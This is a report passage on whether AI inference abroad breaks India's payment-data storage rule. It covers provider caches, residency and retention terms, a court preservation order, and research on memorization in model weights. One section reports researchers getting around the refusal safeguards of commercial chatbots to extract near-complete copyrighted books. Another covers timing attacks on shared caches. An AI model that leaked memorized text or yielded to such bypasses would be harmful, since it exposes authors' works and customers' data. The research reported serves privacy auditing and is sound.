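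Researchers detected caching at eight providers by timing responses. Seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, shared a cache between unrelated customers for at least one model. OpenAI did this for a model that turns text into vectors for search, but shared the cache for its chat model GPT-4o mini only within an organisation. Anthropic, the eighth provider, also shared its cache only within an organisation. The method detects only caching that makes responses noticeably faster, so a negative result does not prove that a provider kept no cache.

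Gu and colleagues informed the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. OpenAI now says that organisations do not share caches, and Microsoft says that Azure subscriptions do not. However, *CachePrune* (2026) notes that confining each cache to one user's session drastically reduces how often a provider can reuse it.

There is disagreement about how much an outsider could have learned from a shared cache. Luo and colleagues point out that common software reuses caches in blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker would have to guess a whole block at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁸⁰ possible blocks. But that estimate assumes arbitrary text, and a payment file is predictable. Someone who knew the company's template and the customer's name might have to guess only the amount.

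Ending this sharing does little to satisfy a rule against storage abroad, because the cache is in the United States whether or not another customer can probe it.

### Where providers store data and where they run models

Cloud companies commonly treat where data is stored and where inference runs as separate choices, and Anthropic's *Data residency* describes them as independent settings. Anthropic offers storage only in the United States, but inference may run anywhere in the world unless the customer pays 10% more to keep it in the United States. These options don't suit an Indian payment company, which may process payment data abroad but must store it in India.

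OpenAI offers eligible customers a choice of ten storage regions, including India, but guarantees inference within the region only for the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. If a company selects India, its data is therefore stored there but may be processed abroad. This is almost exactly what RBI allows, except that OpenAI may also "temporarily store" content outside India, in particular for longer caching. For ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI likewise sells inference residency as an add-on to storage residency.

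Microsoft's "Global" deployments work in a similar way. Microsoft keeps stored data in the geography that the customer designates, but may process prompts wherever it runs the model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) can pass a request to another of its regions within the same broad area, such as Asia-Pacific, and by default stores data only in the region the request came from. The exception is data that it keeps to detect abuse, which it stores in the region that handled the request, according to AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*. Yet AWS tells customers in Switzerland and Austria that prompts exist only in memory in the region that handles the request. These statements could both be correct if they concern different models, so a customer has to check which one applies to the model it plans to use.

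Providers keep abuse logs to identify people who use a model for fraud or hacking, which may take more than one request to notice. OpenAI keeps prompts and responses for this purpose for up to 30 days by default. Microsoft stores samples that its systems have flagged so that employees can review them. An answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025) gave 30 days as the limit. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google may store flagged prompts for up to 90 days in the customer's chosen region, but exempts customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement.

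Business customers can often obtain zero data retention, which Anthropic defines as not storing prompts or responses "at rest" after returning the answer. This definition does not cover data held in memory, which are not at rest. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that a customer has to take several steps to reach zero retention, one of which concerns caching. In 2025 Google Cloud described a cache that kept data for up to 24 hours in the data centre that served the request, unless the customer disabled it. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* describes the default cache as held only in memory.

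The table summarises the terms for business customers who connect their own software to a model. Microsoft calls its equivalent of zero retention "modified abuse monitoring".

| Service | Storage at rest | Inference | Logs and caches | What zero retention leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Region of choice for eligible customers, including India | Within the region for the US, Europe and the UAE; otherwise possibly elsewhere | Abuse logs up to 30 days; caches up to 24 hours | Encrypted caches; features that store files or conversations; images flagged as child abuse; legal duties |
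| Anthropic | United States | Worldwide, or US only | At least 30 days for the most capable models; caches in memory for a set lifetime | Those models; flagged content (up to 2 years); batches and code execution; legal duties |
| Google Cloud | Region of choice | Depends on the endpoint | Flagged prompts up to 90 days; caches in memory | Caches and abuse logs, unless the customer disables them or is exempt; resumable live sessions (24 hours) |
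| Microsoft | Geography of choice | Same geography, a wider zone or worldwide | Flagged samples; caches up to 1 or 24 hours, depending on the model | Caches; features that store conversations |
| AWS | Region of origin | Other regions in the same area, if the customer uses this option | Abuse-detection data for some models, where the request ran | 30-day retention for Anthropic's most capable models |

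Even under the strictest arrangement, some data stays abroad. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, programs that label a request as harmful or harmless. OpenAI does not apply its residency terms to account data, usage statistics and other "system data". Most of this would count as metadata under British Columbia's 2019 exception. It could become payment data under the RBI's definition if the company carelessly used, for example, customers' mobile numbers to label their requests.

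The most capable models come with the least flexibility over data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, including Claude Fable 5.2, for which Anthropic retains prompts and outputs for at least 30 days on every platform. Its reason is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Some customers can get a temporary exemption, and Anthropic is introducing a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI also has an option that uses customer-controlled storage. If that storage can be in India, a company could meet both the provider's safety requirements and RBI's rules.

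### When a court stops the deletion

Every provider's promise to delete data has an exception for legal duties, and in 2025 OpenAI had to apply it on a large scale. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement in federal court in New York. They argued that chats users had deleted might contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

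The order covered consumer versions of ChatGPT and business customers who used OpenAI's models through their own software, unless they had zero data retention. It did not cover ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu versions. In October, the court approved an agreement that ended the duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside. The court later required OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

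An Indian payment company without zero retention could have chosen OpenAI for its 30-day deletion schedule, complied with every term of the contract, and still had customers' files in the United States for more than four months. RBI would have held the company responsible, even though an American judge had decided that the files must be kept. Zero retention protected customers better than a promise to delete logs later, because OpenAI had no log of their prompts to preserve.

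### How copyright law treats short-lived copies

The RBI has not said whether data in a computer's memory count as stored. Courts have had to answer a similar question in copyright cases for decades, because copying a protected work generally requires permission and computers copy everything they process.

Under US copyright law, data counts as a copy only if it lasts "for a period of more than transitory duration". The leading case is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (Second Circuit, 2008). Film and television companies had sued Cablevision, a cable operator that planned to record programmes for its customers on central servers. Before recording, the system held each piece of the broadcast in a buffer for at most 1.2 seconds and then overwrote it. The court ruled that the buffered data did not last long enough to count as a copy.

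It did not say how long would be enough. In *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* (1993), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit had treated a program as copied when a repair technician loaded it into memory and used it to diagnose a fault. A prompt that stays in memory for several seconds falls between the two cases, while a cache that lasts an hour is much closer to *MAI*.

European law uses a different test. The EU's 2001 copyright directive exempts temporary copies that are transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technical process, have no independent economic significance, and are made only to enable a lawful use or a transmission between others. In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice of the EU applied this test to a Danish company that scanned newspapers, searched them for clients' keywords, and printed each keyword with the five words on either side. The court held that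 a copy is transient only if it lasts no longer than the process requires and the computer then deletes it automatically. The scans might have qualified, but the printed extracts did not, because they would last until someone threw the paper away.

A prompt cache would have trouble meeting the *Infopaq* test because it outlasts the answer it was made for. The company could cite a later case, *Public Relations Consultants Association v. Newspaper Licensing Agency* (2014), in which the court accepted the copies a web browser keeps after the reader leaves a page, because they are incidental to browsing and the browser replaces them automatically. But OpenAI charges customers of its newer models 1.25 times the normal input price to write to the cache, or 2.5 times for a longer minimum lifetime. A separate price makes it harder to argue that the copy has no economic significance of its own.

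These cases don't bind a central bank, and they concern authors' rights rather than payment data, but they show two workable ways to define a temporary copy. RBI's fixed deadline resembles the American approach, except that RBI states the number of hours. British Columbia's 2019 condition, which limited access to the time needed for processing, resembles *Infopaq*. The American approach is easier to audit, while the European one adapts better to processes of different lengths.

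### The disputed payment and the 24-hour limit

If India's limit is read literally, nothing from the Pune dispute may remain in the United States once the model has answered, though a lenient reading gives the company another 24 hours.

| What remains in the United States | For how long | Literal reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in working memory | Usually seconds or minutes | Probably complies | Complies |
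| Short-lived cache | Up to an hour after its last use | Breach | Complies if nobody keeps reusing it |
| Extended cache | Up to 24 hours | Breach | Complies, with almost no margin |
| Abuse log | 30 days | Breach | Breach after the first day |

Data left in the server's memory causes the least difficulty. When the answer is complete, software usually marks the space as free without erasing it, and later requests overwrite it, which happens quickly on a busy server. Requiring immediate erasure would make any processing abroad impractical, and the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) expressly permits processing abroad.

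It is less clear whether the cache counts as storage. Microsoft removes its short-lived caches within an hour of their last use, so regular follow-up questions could keep one in place for well over a day. Its newest models use the extended cache by default, and customers cannot shorten or disable it. With a Global deployment, that cache may stay on machines outside India, even though Microsoft stores the abuse logs in India. OpenAI also has a 24-hour maximum and offers no way to clear a cache manually, so a company that discovers a mistake has to wait for the cache to expire.

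Most companies would break the rule through their logs. A standard log is kept for 30 days, which is 29 days longer than even the lenient limit allows, and it contains the customer's name, the account details and the amount in plain words. It also contains the model's answer, which probably repeats some of these details. A log stored in India doesn't break RBI's rule, whoever runs the server, so where the log is stored matters more than how long it is kept.

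A careful company can therefore have the dispute assessed abroad and comply even on the literal reading. With OpenAI, it would select India as the storage region. OpenAI already requires customers who do this to get approval for controls that keep their prompts out of the abuse logs, apart from some flagged images. The company would also have to keep the customer's file out of the cache. OpenAI chooses what to cache by default, but on GPT-5.6 and later models, customers can switch to an explicit mode that caches only the passages they mark. The company could mark nothing, or mark only a long refund policy. Exceptions for legal orders and serious misuse would remain.

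The company would then need evidence for its auditor. Once Microsoft has turned off log storage for abuse monitoring, the customer can see a setting that reads "false". OpenAI reports with each response how many tokens it wrote to the cache, so the company could keep a record showing zero tokens for every disputed payment. Both pieces of evidence come from the provider, and an auditor in Mumbai cannot independently inspect the memory of a machine in Texas.

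## How much of their training data do models memorize?

Logs and caches expire, but anything a model has memorized stays in its weights for as long as someone keeps the file. If the American provider trained a model on the Pune customer's complaint and then deleted the complaint, some of the payment data might still be in the United States. Researchers have studied this mainly by trying to extract training text from models. They find that models reproduce only a small fraction of their training data, but this includes a few entire books. They have much less evidence on records that appear only once in the training data, as a customer's complaint normally would.

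### Measuring extraction

Verbatim extraction means getting a model to output a passage of its training data word for word. If the passage is long and distinctive, this is strong evidence of memorization, because a model is very unlikely to produce such a passage by chance. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorized the passage, since another prompt might have worked. Text that the model repeats from the user's prompt is not evidence of memorization.

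Discoverable extraction deals with this by using a fixed prompt. Researchers take a passage from the training data, usually 100 tokens long, give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. They normally use greedy decoding, in which the software picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt always produces the same answer. The test takes little computing power, and AI companies often report its results when they release a model.

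*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that this test misses a lot, because most real services pick tokens with some randomness and users can ask again. In one example, Pythia, a research model with 12 billion weights, ranked the correct token first at 49 of the 50 positions and second at the other. Greedy decoding took the wrong token at that position and never returned to the original text. When the software instead picked randomly among the 40 most probable tokens, in proportion to their probabilities, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage.

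Their alternative, probabilistic extraction, counts the attempts someone would need. Let *q* be the chance that one attempt yields the text. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For that to be at least *p*, the number of attempts must satisfy:

*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

If *q* is 0.01 and *p* is 0.5, the right-hand side is log 0.5 / log 0.99, or 68.97, so 69 attempts give an even chance of getting the text. A 90% chance takes 230 attempts.

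Software can calculate *q* without making these attempts, by running the passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities that the model assigned to the 50 tokens. The result is tiny unless every probability is very close to 100%. Even at 90% per token, *q* is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Hayes and colleagues tested whether Pythia, a family of language models, could complete 10,000 excerpts from the emails of Enron, an American energy company. The emails are in the Pile, the public dataset used to train Pythia. With greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token, the model with 2.8 billion weights completed 1.3% of the excerpts and the model with 12 billion completed 3.07%. With as many attempts as necessary, they completed 9.04% and 16.07%.

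As a check, the researchers ran the smaller model on 10,000 emails that it had not seen in training, taken from a dataset for testing spam filters. With 500,000 attempts allowed per email, only 0.3% of these emails had at least a 90% chance of being reproduced, compared with 4.4% of the Enron excerpts, so the model was not just guessing plausible emails. But the greedy rate can overstate the risk from someone who makes only a few attempts. The share of excerpts with at least a 50% chance of being reproduced did not match the greedy rate until the model had made more than 17 attempts per excerpt.

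Repeated attempts to extract memorized data are more useful for some kinds of data than for others. Someone who gets ten candidate card numbers from a model may be able to check elsewhere which one is real, but a false sentence in a medical letter is harder to detect.

Tests that require an exact match also miss passages with trivial differences, such as a space around a dash. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) counted 50-token continuations that differed from the original by up to five tokens. They tested OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights, on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data.

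| Test | Exact match | Up to five tokens different |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy attempt | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| At least a 0.1% chance per attempt | 1.42% | 2.57% |

For the same model and text, the highest figure is more than four times the lowest. On Wikipedia articles written after the model was trained, the rates stayed close to zero. For payment data, whether a near match is good enough depends on the field. An account number with one wrong digit is useless, but a complaint with a missing comma still reveals everything the customer wrote.

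### Size, repetition and prompt length

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that outsiders could extract training text from a large language model by querying it. In a 2023 paper, they found that extraction increases with the size of the model, the number of times a text appears in the training data, and the length of the prompt (summarised in Nolte, Finck and Meding, *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data*, 2025).

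Each of these has a plausible explanation. A larger model has more weights in which to encode details. Each repetition of a passage in training adjusts the weights again to make that passage more probable. A longer prompt makes it clearer which passage should follow, so the model produces text that was already encoded in its weights.

Later research has confirmed all three. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), the effect of repetition is the most widely supported finding in the field, and larger models need fewer repetitions to memorize a text. Developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicates from the training data, which often also improves the model.

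Memorization is harder to measure in chatbots because developers train them further to answer questions rather than continue a text. The standard test with a 50-token prompt therefore mostly fails to extract memorized text, even though it is still in the weights. But Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted verbatim training text from ChatGPT in 2023, as Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recount in *Extracting books from production language models*. Nasr and colleagues could not see OpenAI's training data, so they counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text in a large collection that OpenAI had probably used.

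A chatbot's refusal to recite a text is therefore poor evidence that the text is absent from the model. This matters for a ban on storage abroad because the provider has the weights and can run the model without any safeguards.

### Whole books

The largest amounts of extracted text have come from books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with published weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta included in the training data of its Llama models. For each book, they calculated how much of the text lay in 50-token passages that a model, prompted with the preceding 50 tokens, would reproduce with a given probability.

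The table shows some of the results. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | Chance of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
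| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. Given only the opening words of *Harry Potter*, it generated nearly the whole novel, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences from the original were in formatting. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case that isn't typical of the books they tested.

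A model can memorize little of its training data on average and still memorize some texts almost entirely. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. A low average is therefore weak evidence that a model complies with India's rule, which covers all payment data and has no exception for a small percentage.

Models of similar size can differ widely in how much of the same book they reproduce. Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with about 4% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-weight model and 6% for Alibaba's 72-billion-weight model. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not disclosed whether they used Books3, so their models may have seen less of the book. Llama 3.1 70B also reproduced much more text when given longer prompts, going from about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts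 to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. An auditor who uses only short prompts could miss most of what a model has memorized.

To rule out lucky guesses, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near their threshold of a 0.1% chance of being reproduced. In one novel, the most probable passage had a chance of about one in 10 quadrillion.

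Ahmed and colleagues then tried 13 books on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words. From *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered:

- 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet;
- 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro;
- 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3;
- 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

The researchers had to get around safeguards in the Anthropic and OpenAI models, but not in the other two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost all of four books, two of which are still in copyright. Most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text.

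These figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorized, because the settings differed and each figure comes from a single run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% may reflect a better safeguard rather than less memorization. Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about their results in September 2025. Three months later, the method still worked on some of the systems.

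### How much the weights can hold

Extraction tests give a lower limit on memorization, since a better prompt might always reveal more. An upper limit requires a different method. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorization by compression. It defines a text as memorized to the extent that having the model lets someone write the text in fewer bits.

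The calculation relies on a standard result of information theory: if a model gives a text the probability *q*, a suitable code can represent the text in about −log₂ *q* bits. A 50-token passage with a probability of 1% therefore takes about 7 bits. Suppose that a second model, which never saw the passage but has learned the language well, gives each token a probability of 10%. It needs about 166 bits. The difference of roughly 160 bits is information about this particular passage, beyond general knowledge of the language. As a formula:

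memorized bits ≈ log₂ [*p*(text | trained model) / *p*(text | reference model)]

If the reference model predicts the text better, the amount is zero. The subtraction is needed because a model can also produce the right text through general skill, for example by correctly adding two numbers that never appeared together in its training data.

To find the most a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on random strings of 64 tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. As they added more strings, the total number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

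At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights could memorize 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At 4.5 bytes per token, that is about 68 terabytes of text, more than 2,000 times as much as the model could memorize. Even if good compression shrank the text to a tenth of its size, it would still be over 200 times as much as the model could memorize.

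A model of this size therefore cannot hold a full copy of its training data, but 31.5 gigabytes could hold 7 million files the size of the Pune customer's. The capacity limits the total amount a model can memorize, but does not show that any particular record is missing.

The figure of 31.5 gigabytes is rough, partly because a 70-billion-weight model is 3,500 times larger than the largest model in the capacity experiment. The result also depends on the kind of data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, which was based on artificial facts and would give 17.5 gigabytes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight from an experiment with random labels, which would give only 7 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues, however, treat their own figure as a lower limit, because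 training does not necessarily find the best possible weights.

Models that learn from real text also use much of their capacity for general skill. Morris and colleagues trained further models on web pages from which they had carefully removed duplicates. When the training set was very small, the models could complete every training passage after a 32-token prompt. As the set grew, they completed a smaller share, until they did no better on their training text than on text they had never seen. The researchers conclude that with enough data and no duplicates, general skill explains all successful extraction.

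Repetition probably explains why this seems to contradict the results for *Harry Potter*. The web contains many copies of famous books and quotations from them, and removing exact duplicates of web pages leaves some of them in the training data.

### Records that appear only once

Most of these numbers are for public, often repeated text. Researchers can test for memorization reliably only if they know what was in the training data, so they use open collections of books, web pages and Wikipedia articles. Banks and hospitals don't publish their records for these tests. The Enron emails are the closest substitute, and they have been public for years.

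A payment dispute or a blood test usually generates one record. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on such records in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They added invented biographies, book passages and test questions to some models' training data, each between 1 and 256 times, and left out other such texts for comparison.

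They then tried to tell from the model's predictions whether a text had been in the training data, which is called membership inference and is generally easier than extraction. The table shows the best result for the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens. The score is the chance that the method ranks a planted text above one the model never saw, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Copies in the training data | Biographies | Passages from little-known books |
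|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When a text appeared only once in the training data, the method could barely detect that the model had been trained on it, so it is unlikely that anyone could extract the text. This is reassuring for a company if a customer's complaint appears only once in a very large training set.

However, in the models trained on only 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test question was enough to raise scores on three of the test sets, so the same record affects a model more when the training set is smaller. The larger models also memorized texts after fewer repetitions. Commercial models are often much larger than 8 billion weights, which increases the risk, but their developers also train them on far more text, which reduces it. Wei and colleagues say their tests give a lower limit on what the models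 memorized.

Details can also repeat across records that each appear only once. A customer who pays an electricity bill every month generates a new record each time, but the name, mobile number and account number stay the same. Models can also memorize details that are reworded each time. When Wei and colleagues planted paraphrases of a biography instead of exact copies, the model could still supply the person's details. With many repetitions, it supplied them more accurately when given only the name than a model that had seen exact copies.

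How much an outsider can learn from a model also depends on what they already know. When the training data contained 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens almost always picked the right detail from a list if the prompt included most of the rest of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name. A former employee who remembers most of a customer's file is therefore a greater risk than a stranger.

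How much a model memorizes also depends on when it sees a text during training. When Wei and colleagues planted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-weight model had not memorized them. Planting them in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them evenly. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) describes a more complicated pattern, in which models are most receptive about 10% to 20% of the way through training and gradually forget early text unless they see it again.

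*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) examined Pythia models and found that they had still memorized some sequences that occurred only a few times. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict, before training a large model, which sequences it will memorize. A provider therefore cannot promise in advance that the model will not memorize a particular record, even if the average risk is very low. If a model memorized one in 100,000 of the records that appeared only once in its training data, a bank that supplied 10 million such records would leave about 100 of them abroad.

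All of this concerns the first, large-scale stage of training. Fine-tuning uses much smaller datasets, but memorization still depends on how much of a text recurs in the data, according to *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026).

### Storage, compression or learned patterns

Researchers and lawyers who accept the same experimental results still disagree about how to describe a model's weights. Some say the weights store training data, others that they compress it, and others that they contain only patterns learned from it. People who use different descriptions expect different behavior from a model.

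Nolte and colleagues argue that a model stores training data across many overlapping weights. People can't read the data there directly, but they argue that this doesn't matter, because people can't read a JPEG or MP3 file without software either. If they are right, a model should be able to reproduce specific passages that it could not produce from general knowledge of the language alone. Llama's near-perfect reproduction of *Harry Potter* and its failure to reproduce the books from 2025 fit that prediction. Changing the right weights should also remove a passage, and *Don't Forget!* found that altering a small set of weights removed memorized sequences from Pythia models.

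But people who store something usually expect to get it back, and most training data never comes out of a model. Describing the weights as compressed data explains this better. Nolte and colleagues also liken training to making a ZIP file. If training compresses data into limited space, each text should get less room as the training set grows, frequent texts should get more, and copies should often be imperfect. Morris and colleagues' capacity limit, the weaker memorization in the larger *Hubble* training set and the many near-verbatim matches are all consistent with this. A badly compressed photograph in which a few areas have stayed sharp is a better comparison than a ZIP file, which returns every document exactly.

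AI companies often use the third description, and have argued in copyright cases that models contain only "statistical correlations". Hayes and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, likewise write that models do not "contain" bitwise copies of their training data. If the weights hold only general patterns, a model should do about as well on similar text it wasn't trained on as on its training data, and leaving one document out of that data should make little difference.

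For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers picked 1,000 sequences that a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model had memorized, removed every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model. The new model could still complete a significant share of them. Many of the memorized texts were software licences, which exist in many slightly different versions, so the new model could learn the wording from those. Deleting a record before training may therefore not be enough to keep a model from learning what it said. A customer's complaint, for example, might survive in a call note or in the shop's reply.

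However, general patterns cannot explain how a model reproduces a whole novel. A pattern so specific that it determines almost every word of a chapter is a copy of the chapter in another format. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) reconcile the descriptions by explaining that the weights store statistical relationships, which for memorized works are strong enough that the model can often generate the work.

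If storing data means keeping it in a form from which someone can retrieve it, a model stores only the texts it can reproduce. The boundary is a matter of degree because retrieval is probabilistic. Lemley and Cooper expect copyright law to treat a model as containing a copy only if extracting the work is straightforward. A central bank that took the same approach to payment data would have to decide how many attempts are too many. If *q*, the chance of success on each attempt, is 1%, it takes 69 attempts to have an even chance of retrieving the text. If *q* is 0.1%, it takes 693. A computer program can easily make that many attempts in either case.

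## Does fine-tuning a model abroad leave the data there?

Fine-tuning is a likely way for a company's private records to end up in a model's weights. It leaves new files of weights on the provider's computers, and deleting the records does not change those files. How much of the data someone could recover from them depends mainly on how often each detail appeared, how many times the model was trained on the data, and how many weights the training could change.

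### The files that fine-tuning creates

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model and saves a complete new set. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small file of additional ones, called an adapter. A model's weights are arranged in large grids. As Wang and Li (2025) explain in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, LoRA replaces a grid *W*₀ with

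*W* = *W*₀ + *α* · *B* · *A*

If *W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *k*, where *r* is the adapter's rank. The number *α* sets the strength of the change. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid has about 16.8 million weights, but at rank 16, *A* and *B* together have only 131,072.

Training software also saves copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't waste days of work. A checkpoint often includes the files of the optimizer, the part of the software that calculates how much to change each weight. The optimizer uses the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. Adam, a common optimizer, stores two running averages for every weight it trains, one of recent gradients and one of their squares.

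The table gives approximate sizes for a model built like Llama 3.1 8B, assuming 2 bytes per weight, 4 bytes per running average and an adapter on all the main grids.

| File | Full fine-tuning | Adapter of rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | 16 GB | 84 MB |
| Optimizer's running averages | 64 GB | 336 MB |
| One checkpoint containing both | 80 GB | 420 MB |

The software calculates the new weights, checkpoints and running averages from the dataset, but they are separate files. They remain unchanged when a provider deletes the uploaded records.

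Even a small adapter can hold a lot of exact data. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, trained adapters to return the numbers in a phone book when given the names. On an 8-billion-weight model from Alibaba, an adapter of rank 1 returned 2.3% of the numbers correctly, one of rank 16 returned 84.8%, and one of rank 64 returned all of them. The original weights didn't change, so the numbers could only have been in the adapter. The training was meant to produce memorization, which a company would normally try to avoid, but it shows that an adapter can work as a database. A provider can also add the adapter into the original weights, and deleting the separate adapter file then removes nothing from the model.

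Someone who has both the original and the fine-tuned weights can also learn about the data without querying the model. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the difference between the two sets of weights to find documents similar to the training data in a large public collection. This shows what kind of text a company used, but does not recover the private records. In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026) reconstructed training examples from weights, but only with standard sets of small images. Their attacks worked less well on models trained with Adam than on those trained with two other optimizers.

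### Testing a model with a planted secret

A company that wants to know what its fine-tuned model has memorized can plant a secret in the training data and look for it afterwards. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced this test in *The Secret Sharer*. They added a sentence such as "The random number is 281265017" to the training text, trained the model, and compared the probability it gave to the planted number with the probabilities of all other nine-digit numbers. They call the result exposure:

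exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, counting those that start with zero. If the model ranks the planted number first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 29.9 bits. If the number ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 19.9 bits. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses that someone with access to the model would need to find it.

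In one experiment, the planted number was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed by one digit. Simply letting the model complete the sentence would not have revealed it, because the model's most probable first digit was 0 and the planted number started with 2. But a search program found a number planted this way in about 100,000 queries. The model had only 600,000 weights, and the number appeared once in each pass over the training data.

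Memorization also started early. In a training run on a smaller part of the text, exposure was 3 bits after one pass and 8 bits after three. The researchers could still extract the number when they used standard methods to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. They also trained separate models on the emails of individual Enron employees and recovered three of ten real credit card and social security numbers.

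A large training dataset can make a model less likely to memorize a secret. When Carlini and colleagues tested the model behind Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing emails, a phrase inserted 10,000 times among a billion sequences had an exposure (a measure of memorization) of only 10 bits. Fine-tuning datasets are usually much smaller.

### Repetition, passes and adapters

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) is the most direct recent test. The researchers planted email addresses and phone numbers between 1 and 50 times in 75,000 ordinary training examples. They trained adapters on four models with 1 to 2 billion weights, using three passes over the data. They then gave each model the text that preceded an address or number and checked whether it produced the missing detail.

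The models almost never reproduced details that appeared only once in the training data. The researchers tested Google's Gemma 2 on the same 50 details, repeated different numbers of times. It returned none of them after one copy, 36% after five, 90% after ten and 98% after fifty. Other models needed more repetition. Gemma 3 returned almost none after ten copies, but 62% after fifty. A company therefore can't choose a safe number of repetitions based on tests of a different model.

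Making more passes over the data has a similar effect to including more copies of it. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after 16 passes, a 7-billion-weight model had memorized its fine-tuning set almost perfectly, whether the set contained 200 or 3,200 examples. *SOFT* (2025) found that even one pass of full fine-tuning made it considerably easier to tell which records a company had used, though recovering records is harder than telling whether they were used.

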